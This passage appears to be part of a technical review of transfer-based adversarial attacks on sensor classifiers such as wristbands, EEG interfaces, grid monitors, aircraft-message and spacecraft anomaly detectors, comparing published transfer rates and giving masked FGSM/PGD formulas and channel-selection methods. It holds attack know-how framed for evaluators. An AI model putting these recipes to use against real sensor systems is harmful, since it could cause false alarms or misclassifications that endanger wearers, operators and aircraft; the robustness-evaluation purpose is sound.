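A targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen label scores higher than every other label, not only the correct one. Suppose the wristband's classifier gives a window the scores 2.0 for walking, 1.7 for climbing stairs and 0.5 for lying down. An attacker wants the label "lying down", and the transferred perturbation lowers the walking score by 0.4 and raises the lying-down score by 0.4. The scores are now 1.6, 1.7 and 0.9, so the label changes to "climbing stairs", which counts as a success for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one.

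A targeted attack therefore requires the two models to be more alike than an untargeted one does. They must share the patterns that identify the chosen class as well as those that identify the true one, and place the remaining classes similarly. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, even when a perturbation fooled both the deep network and the RBF network, the two predicted different wrong digits in nearly half the cases.

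In an untargeted attack, a larger budget can make up for weak agreement between the models because heavy distortion alone causes errors, though such distortion rarely produces one particular label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that untargeted success on images at ε = 16/255 may reflect general damage rather than a shared weakness, so they test untargeted attacks at 4/255 and keep 16/255 for targeted ones. At 4/255, most targeted attacks succeeded almost 0% of the time. On wearable sensors, Sah and Ghasemzadeh report targeted success scores from 0% to 80%.

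### What should hold for sensor data

The linear arithmetic applies to any list of numbers, including a window of sensor readings. Time-series networks also share many near-linear parts with image networks, so alignment and sensitivity should matter for them too. But the advantage of a transferred perturbation over random noise depends on the number of inputs. With n equally weighted inputs, the perturbation's effect is (2p − 1)√n times the typical effect of noise of the same size. At 60% agreement (p = 0.6), the ratio is about 77 for a photograph with 150,000 values, 6.8 for the wristband's 1,152 readings and only 1.3 for a classifier that uses 45 summary statistics. A weak proxy that works well on images may therefore do little better than noise on a small set of sensor features.

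The fragile-features explanation is plausible for sensors, but most of the evidence for it comes from image experiments. Sah and Ghasemzadeh use it to interpret their results on wearables. An evaluator could test it by repeating the relabelling experiment with sensor windows, which needs only the existing proxy and training code. The toy results on superposition suggest that transfer should be strong where channels are highly correlated, as the axes of a sensor on a moving wrist often are. However, real sensor classifiers are much more complex than the toy models.

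#### Noise, wearers and sensor positions

Noise in the training data makes each learned weight less certain, so two models trained on separate recordings are more likely to learn opposite signs for it. Suppose each model's error in estimating a weight is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the size of the weight. Each model then gets the sign right 84% of the time, and the two signs match 73% of the time. In the three-channel example, with the target's weights still at 0.1, the transferred shift would be 1.4. If the standard deviation doubles, the signs match only 57% of the time and the shift drops to 0.44, which is less than the margin of 0.5. More training data would reduce the error.

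A proxy can also learn patterns specific to the people in its training data, and more data from the same people doesn't fix this. If the attacker recorded only young adults, the proxy may have learned small patterns in their stride that don't occur in the older people whose data trained the target. Both models are more likely to have learned patterns common to nearly everyone, such as the strong, regular impact of each step. Perturbations made on a proxy trained on many different people should therefore transfer better than those made on a proxy trained on a few.

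Changing a sensor's position can reverse a perturbation's effect on the target. If the device that recorded the attacker's training data was rotated 180 degrees around one axis relative to the target's device, its readings on the other two axes have the opposite sign. In the example, the unaffected channel still lowers the target's score by 0.2, but the other two now raise it by 0.2 each, so the perturbation makes the target more confident in the correct label. Moving the sensor from the wrist to the ankle changes the signal less regularly, and flipping signs would not undo the change. These predictions come from the linear case, but they match Sah and Ghasemzadeh's finding that transfer falls sharply as the two models' data become more different.

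An evaluator with access to the target's gradients can measure how well the proxy's gradient signs match them. For each test window, they compute p, the fraction of the target's total absolute gradient that lies where its sign matches the proxy's. A single FGSM step should retain a share 2p − 1 of the white-box effect if both losses are nearly linear. If 2p − 1 is high but the attack still fails, the likely causes are a budget too small for the target's margin or a loss that curves within the budget. If 2p − 1 is close to zero, the proxy has learned different patterns from the target, and a stronger attack on the same proxy is unlikely to help.

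## Transfer rates measured on sensor data

Published transfer rates for sensor data range from under 1% to over 90%, even though the attacker could change every channel in all of these tests. Some of this spread reflects real differences in transfer, because some proxies resemble their targets much more than others do. The rest comes from differences in the perturbation budget and in how the researchers defined success.

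### Different networks, same training data

Cheng and colleagues published the most recent of these tests in 2025. Their dataset holds 1,204 labelled windows from the western US grid in four classes: line events, generator events, oscillations and normal operation. They trained five convolutional networks on it, all with designs borrowed from image recognition. Then they computed perturbations on each network and tested them on the other four. The table shows the share of FGSM-perturbed windows that each target misclassified. Results are white-box where the proxy and the target are the same network.

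| Proxy | VGG13 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 86.95% | 10.97% | 17.39% | 17.39% | 20.08% |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.83% | 97.51% | 8.90% | 10.55% | 12.83% |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.45% | 12.83% | 95.44% | 10.28% | 19.25% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.77% | 39.33% | 32.29% | 100% | 61.28% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.45% | 22.15% | 14.69% | 40.37% | 94.61% |

The transfer rate averaged 20.4% over the 20 pairs of different networks. Perturbations transferred best between the two ResNets, which differ mainly in depth. The other 18 pairs averaged 17.0%.

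The choice of proxy mattered more than the choice of target. The transfer rate, averaged over a proxy's four targets, was 38.9% for ResNet-18 and 9.8% for MobileNetV2. The averages by target ranged only from 14.1% to 28.4%. The rate also depended on direction, at 39.33% from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 and 10.55% the other way. Gradient alignment can't explain that gap on its own, because the angle between two networks' gradients at a given input is the same in both directions. ResNet-18 may have a smoother loss, or MobileNetV2 may be more sensitive.

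Cheng and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget behind these figures, and their L2 limit of 40 applies only to the attacks that query the target. They also give no clean accuracy for the five networks, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the attack. Across all three attacks, 74 of the 75 percentages are whole multiples of 1/483, which suggests that they counted the same 483 windows every time, whether or not the perturbation had fooled the proxy. The lowest rate, 6.83%, would then be 33 windows. Two attacks computed on MobileNetV2 gave exactly this rate against VGG13, which would make sense if VGG13 already misclassified most of those windows when they were clean.

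The other two attacks were DeepFool, which steps repeatedly towards the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the proxy. Their mean transfer rates were 27.3% and 16.0% respectively, although both fooled the proxy more than 85% of the time. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations may have been too small to reach the target's boundary. DeepFool's higher rate is harder to explain because it also aims close to the proxy's boundary, but it may have made larger changes.

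Cheng and colleagues conclude that transfer is weaker on grid data than on images, where it can exceed 60%, and suggest that the signals' dimensions and distribution are responsible. The comparison is weak without a perturbation budget. The small training set is a more plausible cause, because large networks trained on at most 1,204 windows can easily learn different patterns. A shortage of inputs is unlikely to be the cause, since each window has 57,600 values.

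Transfer looked stronger in the first large test on time series, which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran in 2019 on 85 single-channel datasets. They computed perturbations on a ResNet with ε = 0.1 and tested them on a fully convolutional network (FCN) trained on the same datasets. The FCN's accuracy fell by an average of 38.2% with FGSM and 42.8% with BIM, apparently in percentage points. The ResNet's own accuracy fell by 43.2% and 56.89%, so the transferred attacks kept 88% and 75% of their effect, respectively.

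These two networks are similar, like the two ResNets in the grid test. Both are convolutional networks that average the filters' output over time. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report no noise baseline, so part of the fall may come from disturbance alone. They found that short series were harder to attack on the ResNet. In their example of the shortest series, which has 24 readings of electricity demand, both attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3 to fool the network. This fits the linear arithmetic, in which a perturbation's effect grows with the number of inputs.

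#### Brain signals

*On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* shows the effect of architecture most clearly, and it states its perturbation budgets and includes a noise baseline. Its networks classify windows of EEG from 22 to 56 electrodes. The labels in the P300 dataset are whether a person has just seen the image they were looking for, those in the ERN dataset are whether the feedback they saw was wrong, and those in a third dataset are which of four movements they were imagining. The budget was 0.1 for P300 and ERN and 0.05 for the third dataset, in rescaled units. The attack is FGSM with the proxy's own prediction in place of the true label, which an attacker may not know.

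The table gives accuracy on P300 when each network was trained and tested on recordings of the same person. The proxy and target were trained on the same data.

| Target | Clean | Random noise | EEGNet as proxy | DeepCNN as proxy | ShallowCNN as proxy | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 81.7% | 81.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 67.5% | 19.5% |
| DeepCNN | 83.7% | 83.5% | 38.7% | 30.7% | 71.1% | 20.5% |
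| ShallowCNN | 82.4% | 82.6% | 67.6% | 63.9% | 32.4% | 18.7% |

With the same data and budget, EEGNet lost 53 points of accuracy when the proxy was DeepCNN and 14 when it was ShallowCNN. This may be because DeepCNN's perturbations were more similar to EEGNet's. EEGNet's perturbations lay mostly between 3 and 5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds of the window, and DeepCNN's were only a little more scattered, while ShallowCNN's were spread almost evenly over all times and frequencies. Across all three datasets, including tests on people who were not in the training data, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 53.4 points when the proxy and target had different architectures.

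Loss of accuracy can understate how often an attack works. In the ERN test on unseen people, the white-box attack lowered DeepCNN's accuracy from 67.19% to 32.81% and ShallowCNN's from 67.54% to 32.46%. Each pair adds up to 100%, as it would if the attack flipped every predicted label in this two-class task and so corrected the wrong ones. The attack probably succeeded on every window the network had classified correctly, yet accuracy fell by only about 35 points.

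The same effect can make a transferred attack look stronger than a white-box one. On those data, EEGNet's accuracy was 39.0% under its own white-box attack and 32.6% under the attack transferred from DeepCNN. When EEGNet's original prediction was wrong, its own attack tended to correct it, while the DeepCNN attack often started from a different prediction.

The perturbations also worked on an older kind of classifier that combines spatial filters with a linear model. On averages of ten P300 recordings, its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on each class) was 89.3%. The perturbations lowered it to between 55.0% and 69.6%, depending on the proxy. Random noise lowered it to 77.8%, so disturbing the signal at all accounts for at least a third of each drop.

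#### Summary statistics from wearables

In 2020, Sah and Ghasemzadeh reported some of the highest transfer rates, using accelerometer data from three activity datasets. In the UCI dataset, 30 people wore a phone at the waist. In MHEALTH, ten volunteers wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. In Daily Log, seven people carried phones and watches through their normal day.

To compare different kinds of model, Sah and Ghasemzadeh reduced each window to 45 statistics. The proxy was a small neural network, and the five targets were a support-vector machine, logistic regression, nearest neighbour, a decision tree and a random forest. All of these models were trained on the same data. FGSM's success scores were 81.4–86.6% on UCI, 73.6–89.5% on MHEALTH and 56.9–83.0% on Daily Log.

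These scores are weak evidence about attacks on raw signals, because the budget was a quarter of the full range and a computed perturbation gains little over noise on so few inputs. The decision tree scored higher than the proxy used to compute the perturbations, at 89.5% against 87.1% on MHEALTH and 83.0% against 78.1% on Daily Log. That would be odd if the errors came mainly from patterns specific to the proxy. Sah and Ghasemzadeh didn't test random noise, which would have shown whether the computed perturbations caused more errors than noise of the same size.

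They recommend decision trees and nearest neighbour as more robust choices for wearables. Their targeted results partly support this, but their untargeted results don't. With BIM on Daily Log, for example, the decision tree scored 79.9%, while the other four targets scored between 51.7% and 55.3%.

Transfer rates varied far more for targeted attacks, which had to produce the label "sitting". The highest rate was 76.8%, against logistic regression on MHEALTH, while no targeted attack exceeded 0.55% against the support-vector machine on Daily Log.

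### Other people, body positions and datasets

In their remaining tests, Sah and Ghasemzadeh used raw windows of 128 time steps from three accelerometer axes, or 384 readings each. The proxy and target were convolutional networks of the same design, so they differed mainly in their data. The perturbation budget ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In the test across people, half of each dataset's participants supplied the proxy's training data and the other half supplied the target's. Sah and Ghasemzadeh found high untargeted transfer on UCI and MHEALTH and less on Daily Log, while targeted attacks failed on all three. The models' accuracy on each other's clean data was also lowest on Daily Log, at 25% and 34%, compared with about 62% in both directions on UCI and 67% and 81% on MHEALTH. The two Daily Log models had evidently learned very different things, perhaps because they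 were trained on only three and four people and the signals were unfiltered.

For body positions, they used the three MHEALTH sensors and tested each pair in one direction:

| Proxy → target | Untargeted success | Targeted success ("sitting") | Target's accuracy on clean windows from the proxy's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right wrist → chest | up to more than 90% | up to 80% | 23.6% |
| Left ankle → right wrist | up to 98% | 0% | 19.9% |
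| Chest → left ankle | 0–40% | almost 0% | 18.8% |

They attribute the pattern to distance, since the wrist and chest are closer together than either is to the ankle. This fits the targeted scores but not the untargeted ones, where transfer from ankle to wrist was most successful. They also argue that attacks transfer better when the target is more accurate on the proxy's clean data. Here that accuracy varies by less than 5 points, while targeted success varies from 0% to 80%, so other factors must matter more.

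The hardest case for the attacker is a proxy trained on one dataset and a target trained on another, which changes the people, the device and the processing at once. The table gives untargeted success scores:

| Proxy data → target data | Attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI → MHEALTH | FGSM | 0.11% | 0.85% | 11.96% | 36.15% |
| UCI → MHEALTH | BIM | 0.19% | 0.62% | 8.03% | 25.78% |
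| Daily Log → UCI | FGSM | 11.80% | 27.88% | 51.20% | 82.52% |
| Daily Log → UCI | BIM | 7.08% | 13.75% | 33.43% | 55.09% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe transfer between datasets as very low, which seems inconsistent with the 82.52% rate. That rate was reached only at the largest budget, but even at ε = 0.1 the transfer rates for the two pairs of datasets differ by a factor of about 100 under FGSM. Phones supplied all of the UCI data and part of the Daily Log data, whereas MHEALTH used dedicated sensors strapped to the body. This may have made the UCI and Daily Log data more alike, though the experiment can't separate this from other differences.

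FGSM transferred better than BIM in seven of the eight comparisons, although BIM fooled the proxy more often in all eight. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the proxy every time but almost never transferred from UCI to MHEALTH, scoring 0.03% at every budget. Targeted attacks always scored 0% for that pair. From Daily Log to UCI, their highest score was 11.7%, at the smallest budget.

#### Which windows did the scores count?

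The support-vector machine's score on the smartphone (UCI) data is implausibly low, and so are others. Across the three datasets, 8 of the Carlini-Wagner attack's 15 transfer scores are below the target's error rate on clean data, which doesn't fit the published definition of the success score.

The results across body positions are more extreme. The ankle model misclassified 81% of clean chest windows, but attacks transferred from the chest model to the ankle model scored only 0% to 40%. If the perturbed windows came from the chest sensor, as the threat model implies, the perturbations would have had to correct at least about half of the ankle model's mistakes.

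The chest model correctly classified only 24% of clean wrist windows, so the wrist-to-chest result depends on whether the scores include windows that the model misclassified before the attack. If they don't, a score above 90% is based on only about a quarter of the windows.

The test also differs from a real attack. A classifier in a chest strap receives signals from the chest, so an attacker has to perturb those. It would be more useful to train the proxy on wrist data and use it to compute perturbations for chest windows.

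### Adding queries to a proxy

An attacker who can query the target can use a proxy to make the search shorter. Cheng and colleagues built such an attack for the grid classifiers, assuming that the attacker had trained the proxy on leaked or intercepted data. At each step it combines two directions:

g = g₁ / ‖g₁‖₂ + e^(−kd) · g₂ / ‖g₂‖₂.

Here g₁ is the sign of the target's gradient, which the attacker estimates from queries with BitSchedule, an existing method. The second direction, g₂, comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack on the proxy. The step number k starts at 0, and d was 1. Dividing by the norms gives both directions equal length, so the proxy's weight relative to the target's is 1 at the first step, 0.37 at the second and 0.14 at the third. From the sixth step on, it is below 0.01. The formula therefore gives the proxy at most an equal share, although Cheng and colleagues say that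 it dominates at first.

They compared this hybrid with BitSchedule alone, using ResNet-18 as the proxy. Each attack had 1,000 queries per window and had to stay within the L2, signal-to-noise and MMD limits.

| Target | Success, queries alone | Success, with proxy | Mean queries alone | Mean queries with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 42.65% | 47.01% | 732 | 669 |
| MobileNetV2 | 57.55% | 64.59% | 615 | 486 |
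| DenseNet-121 | 28.57% | 36.23% | 790 | 677 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.65% | 63.35% | 715 | 404 |

The gain was larger when the proxy's perturbations transferred better. It was 21 points for ResNet-50, where perturbations from ResNet-18 had transferred best, and 4 points for VGG13, where they had transferred worst. A few early steps in a good direction evidently helped as much as hundreds of queries.

The hybrid's 63.35% against ResNet-50 can't be fairly compared with the 61.28% that FGSM reached without any queries, because the hybrid was subject to three limits on the perturbation and the FGSM figure has no stated limit.

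The work on brain signals used queries to label the proxy's training data. It assumes an attacker who buys a device, records one or two people who were not in the device's training set, and trains a proxy on those recordings with the labels the device returns. On P300, EEGNet's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 39.6% when the proxy was also an EEGNet, and to about 52% when the proxy used either of the other architectures. Across the three datasets, attacks lowered the target's accuracy by between 4.6 and 45.9 percentage points when the proxy and target had different architectures.

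### Anomaly detectors

Some sensor systems only sort readings into normal and abnormal. The detectors in the next two studies learn to predict or reconstruct normal readings and raise an alarm when the error, or a score based on it, exceeds a threshold. FGSM and BIM increase that error, so they mostly cause false alarms.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*, tested detectors for the position, speed and heading messages that aircraft broadcast by radio. The messages are unencrypted, so an attacker with a software-defined radio can forge them. The proxy was a recurrent network (LSTM), and ε was 0.07 in unstated units. The table shows how far the accuracy of three other detectors fell, read as percentage points:

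| Attack on the proxy | GRU (recurrent) | LSTM encoder-decoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.63 | 17.41 | 14.24 |
| BIM | 23.54 | 21.74 | 17.48 |
| TNAI-FGSM | 36.87 | 35.38 | 28.53 |

Luo and colleagues' own method, TNAI-FGSM, averages the gradient over six time steps on either side of each reading and adds momentum. It roughly doubled FGSM's effect, but it was also much stronger on the models that supplied the gradients. Luo and colleagues attribute the better transfer to momentum, but they did not test momentum separately from the averaging.

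These losses are larger than they look because half of the test data were anomalies, so a detector that flags everything would still be 50% accurate. Before the attack, the GRU had an accuracy of 90.0% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. If it missed no more anomalies after its accuracy fell by 36.87 points, it must have flagged at least 83% of normal readings.

Luo and colleagues found that attacks with access to the gradients made detectors slightly better at catching real anomalies. An attacker who wanted to hide a false aircraft position would instead need a perturbation that lowers the error. Luo and colleagues didn't include a noise baseline, which is particularly important for this kind of detector because random noise is also hard to predict and could set off alarms on its own.

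Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked anomaly detectors for spacecraft and computer servers with ε = 0.1 on z-scored data. Each proxy was a simpler model related to its target, such as a plain graph neural network for a more elaborate one. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected and has a maximum of 1.

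| Data | Clean | FGSM, transferred | FGSM, white-box | PGD, transferred | PGD, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.687 |
| Soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.847 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.775 |
| Servers | 0.999 | 0.852 | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.665 |
| Synthetic | 0.890 | 0.671 | 0.493 | 0.655 | 0.492 |

The transferred attacks kept 52% to 86% of the white-box effect. On a detector in use at the Korean Aerospace Research Institute, they produced about one third to two thirds of the white-box rise in prediction error, depending on the satellite subsystem. The institute took the system offline after Tariq and colleagues reported the weakness. Tariq and colleagues assume the attacker can obtain suitable training data for the proxy, which may be unrealistic for a satellite operator's private telemetry.

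### Comparing the studies

The table covers attacks between different models and leaves out those that query the target. Unless it says otherwise, the results are for FGSM.

| Study | Data | Shared training data? | Budget | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Grid, 160 channels | Yes | Not stated | Share misclassified | 6.8–61.3% |
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | 85 single-channel datasets | Yes | 0.1 | Fall in accuracy | 38.2 points |
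| *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* | Brain signals, 22–56 channels | Yes | 0.1 or 0.05, rescaled | Fall in accuracy | 2.5–53.4 points |
| Sah and Ghasemzadeh, models | 45 accelerometer statistics | Yes | 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 | Success score, count unclear | 56.9–89.5% |
| Same, body positions | 3 accelerometer axes | No | 0.1–0.9, same scale | Same | 0–98%, all attacks |
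| Same, datasets | 3 accelerometer axes | No | 0.1–0.9, same scale | Same | 0.11–82.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | Aircraft messages, 5 variables | Yes | 0.07, units not stated | Fall in accuracy | 14.2–18.6 points |
| Tariq and colleagues | Spacecraft, servers and synthetic data, 27–55 channels | Assumed available | 0.1 standard deviations | Fall in F1 | 0.05–0.22 |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because each study mostly keeps the same budget, data and method of counting. They can therefore show the effect of changing the proxy or enlarging ε. The brain-signal results show the effect of architecture most clearly, and the tests between datasets show the effect of the budget.

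The most comparable rows are those for the 85 single-channel datasets and the brain signals. Both report the accuracy lost when the models shared training data, with budgets of about 0.1. Accuracy fell by 38 points on the single-channel datasets. On the brain signals, with networks trained and tested on the same person, attacks between different architectures lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points on P300 and 10 on ERN. The difference could be due to the close relationship between the ResNet and the FCN or to the data, and the single-channel tests have no noise baseline to help decide.

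None of these studies isolates the effect of sharing training data. The scores for wearables fall from above 56% between models to 11.96% between UCI and MHEALTH at the same ε of 0.5, but the inputs also changed from 45 statistics to 384 raw readings, and the kinds of model changed too. A clean test would be to train two proxies of the same design, one on the target's training windows and one on windows from other people, and attack the same target with both.

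Evidence is also mixed on whether FGSM or iterative attacks transfer better. BIM or PGD transferred better in the single-channel, aircraft and spacecraft tests, where the proxy and target had the same or similar training data. FGSM did better in most of the tests between different activity datasets. Extra iterations may improve transfer only when the proxy approximates the target well. However, FGSM also beat BIM against all five targets on the Daily Log statistics, even though the proxy and targets shared training data.

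The two tests between datasets are the closest evidence for the wristband, but they can't replace a test on the wristband itself. In these tests, the attacker has recordings of other people from another device. At ε = 0.1, or 5% of the full range, FGSM scored 0.11% in one test and 11.80% in the other.

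## Restricting the perturbation to chosen channels

A magnet near the wristband changes only three of its nine channels. To simulate an attacker who can change only some channels, the evaluator keeps the same proxy and target and adds a channel mask to FGSM or PGD. Restricting the attack to fewer channels weakens it by an amount that depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation, and can also make it easier to detect.

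### Masked FGSM and masked PGD

The mask m repeats its ones (open channels) and zeros (closed channels) at every time step, so that it has the same shape as the window. Masked FGSM is

δ = ε · m ⊙ sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)),

where ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. In the earlier example with two channels and three time steps, closing channel 2 cuts the expected rise in the loss from 0.172 to 0.092.

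Masked PGD applies the mask to every step and then clips to the budget:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · m ⊙ sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δₖ), y)), −ε, ε).

The random start needs the mask too, because masked steps never change an unattacked channel and any noise the start puts there would stay until the end. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which attacks one worn sensor at a time, also multiplies the whole perturbation by the mask after each clip. Under an L∞ budget, masking before or after clipping gives the same result, because clipping treats each reading separately.

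Under an L2 budget the order matters. An L2 step divides the gradient by its length and then moves a distance α. If the attacker masks after dividing, the step loses its closed part and comes out too short. With nine channels of equally strong gradient and one open, each step shrinks to a third of α. Ten steps of ε/5 should cover a distance of 2ε but cover at most 0.67ε, so the attack never uses its full budget. The attacker should mask the gradient first and rescale it afterwards:

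δₖ₊₁ = P(δₖ + α · (m ⊙ gₖ) / ‖m ⊙ gₖ‖₂).

Here gₖ is the gradient at step k, and P shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, normalise in this order. They also found that some standard step sizes left the perturbation well inside the budget, so they set α to 2ε/√K for K steps. The momentum method divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so the mask must be applied before this division too. Otherwise, gradients in closed channels would affect how much each step counts.

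Running an ordinary attack on all channels and discarding the changes to the closed ones at the end is simpler but weaker, because each step is calculated with the closed channels changing too. Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, attacked a tenth of the 325 roadside sensors that supply a traffic forecaster in the San Francisco Bay Area. Masking at every step raised the average forecasting error from 1.98 to 6.13, while running ordinary PGD and keeping only the changes to the chosen sensors raised it to 4.60.

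Like the budget, the mask must apply to the raw signal. Suppose the wristband's software also calculates the overall strength of the acceleration from its three axes and gives it to the network as a tenth input. A mask on the network's inputs could then let one axis change while holding the overall strength fixed, which would not happen in a real signal.

#### Channels the attacker cannot read

Both formulas require the attacker to read every channel, since the gradient depends on the whole window. An attacker who has broken into one device may see only that device's readings. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) studied this case on the MHEALTH recordings, with an attacker who controls the ankle device and sees no readings from the chest or wrist.

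Kurniawan and colleagues trained one network on data from eight people other than the victim to estimate the missing channels from the ankle readings. They then trained a generator to perturb the ankle channels, using the victim's real ankle readings and the estimates for the rest. During the attack, the generator needs only the ankle readings. They assume the attacker has accurate knowledge of the target model. A transfer-only attacker would have to train the generator on a proxy, and errors in the proxy would add to errors in the estimated channels.

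### What the restriction costs

For a linear classifier, a white-box FGSM step on the open channels lowers the score by

ε · Σ |w(i)|, summed over the open readings.

If all C channels carry equal weight and the attacker perturbs only k of them, the perturbation has k/C of the effect of attacking all channels. This assumes a fixed L∞ budget, so the limit on how far each reading can move stays the same.

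A fixed L2 budget is more generous. The perturbation now covers k/C as many readings, so each change can be √(C/k) times as large without increasing the norm. The effect that remains is (k/C) · √(C/k) = √(k/C). If the proxy matches the target equally well in every channel, the same fractions apply to a transferred attack. For the wristband they are:

| Open channels, of nine | Effect left, fixed L∞ budget | Effect left, fixed L2 budget | Change per reading, fixed L2 budget |
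|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 82% | 1.22ε |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 1.73ε |
| 1 | 11% | 33% | 3ε |

Comparing a full attack with a masked one therefore requires stating which budget stayed fixed. With one open channel, the L2 rule leaves three times as much of the effect as the L∞ rule, only because it allows changes three times as large. The budgets also need to be stated when comparing two masked attacks. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework* compares its method at ε = 0.6 with standard PGD at ε = 0.2, on data scaled from 0 to 1, so the larger budget may explain part of the method's advantage.

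#### Do the rules hold for neural networks?

Godfrey and colleagues derived both rules from a linear classifier and tested them on three image networks. They let PGD change only a random subset of the input values and plotted the success rate against the budget ε for different subset sizes. The curves were far apart, but they nearly coincided once the researchers multiplied ε by the share of values PGD could change (for L∞) or by the square root of that share (for L2).

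Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already proved a version of the square-root rule in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the attacker can change the input only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the smallest L2 change that crosses the decision boundary grows by a factor of about √(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, the change has to be about ten times as large. For a neural network, the proof requires a nearly flat decision boundary, and the boundary has to be flatter when the attacker can use fewer dimensions, so the rule is least certain for a single channel.

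A random tenth of an image's values samples every region, so it carries close to a tenth of the total weight, whereas one sensor axis may carry half the weight or almost none. For channels, k/C is therefore an average over possible masks, and any particular mask can do much better or worse.

Godfrey and colleagues report that attack success fell sharply only when fewer than about 10% of the values could be perturbed. One of the wristband's nine channels contains about 11% of the values, but this threshold can't be applied to a transfer test because their attacks were white-box. A white-box attack can often lose much of its effect and still succeed, whereas a transferred attack usually has a smaller margin.

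### The three-channel example with one channel open

In the earlier example, the target's score for the correct label starts at 0.5, ε is 0.1, and each of the 300 readings can move the score by 0.01. If the attacker can perturb only one channel, only 100 readings can be changed. A white-box attack then lowers the score by 1.0 instead of 3.0, which is still twice the margin of 0.5.

The proxy's signs match the target's on 60 of those 100 readings. The transferred attack lowers the score by 0.6 on these 60 and raises it by 0.4 on the other 40, so the net fall is 0.2 instead of 0.6. This no longer changes the label, and the attacker has to raise ε to 0.25 to reach the decision boundary.

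If the open channel carries half of the target's total weight, the transferred shift is 0.3 and an ε of 0.167 is enough:

| Open channels | White-box shift at ε = 0.1 | Transferred shift at ε = 0.1 | ε at which the transferred attack reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.083 |
| One, with a third of the weight | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| One, with half of the weight | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.167 |

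The white-box attack can lose five sixths of its effect before it fails, but the transferred attack can lose only one sixth. Excluding any one of the three equal channels from the perturbation stops the transferred attack, because the other two give a shift of 0.4, which is too small. A white-box test under the same mask would not reveal this protection, because the white-box attack would still succeed.

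The choice of norm can also change whether the attack succeeds. Holding the L2 norm at its full-channel value lets each reading in the open channel move by 0.173. The attack then fails if the channel has a third of the weight (a transferred shift of 0.35) and succeeds if it has half (0.52). With the L∞ budget fixed at 0.1, it fails in both cases.

Restricting the perturbation to one channel also reduces its advantage over random noise. When all three channels are attacked, the transferred perturbation shifts the score by 0.6, about 3.5 times the typical shift of 0.17 from noise. When one channel is attacked, it shifts the score by 0.2, twice the typical shift of 0.1 from noise.

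### Ways to choose the channels

#### By access

To represent a real attacker, the evaluator perturbs only the exposed channels, usually in groups, and needs no model to choose them. *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023) groups sensors by shared risk. Sensors connected to one computer form a group because breaking into the computer exposes them all. Sensors of the same type may also share a flaw.

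#### By the proxy's gradient

To find the most damaging mask of a given size, the attacker can rank channels by the proxy's gradient. Under an L∞ budget, a channel's score is the sum of its gradient's absolute values, and under an L2 budget it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose one channel has a gradient of 1.0 at a single time step and zero elsewhere, while another has 0.05 at each of 100 steps. The second channel ranks higher under L∞ (5.0 to 1.0), and the first ranks higher under L2 (1.0 to 0.5).

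The attacker should calculate a channel's score in each window and then average the scores. Averaging the raw gradients first can hide a sensitive channel, because gradients that are positive in half of the windows and negative in the rest can cancel. Liu and colleagues average the gradients over a batch of inputs before scoring each sensor. They found that very large batches weakened the attack, perhaps because the averaging smoothed the gradients.

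Kurniawan and colleagues measured each sensor's influence with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the window, then multiplies it by the difference between the two. This shows how much a reading contributed to the output, not how far an attacker could move the output by changing that reading. If the baseline is zero, a gyroscope that reads zero while the wearer sits still gets a score of zero, even if a small false rotation would change the label.

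An attacker can also choose channels to make the attack harder to notice. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) changes a single variable in the input to a factory's fault classifier. It uses the Jacobian, the table of gradients of every output, to choose a variable that can be changed without making the sample stand out on the kind of two-dimensional plot an operator might inspect.

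#### By trying each mask

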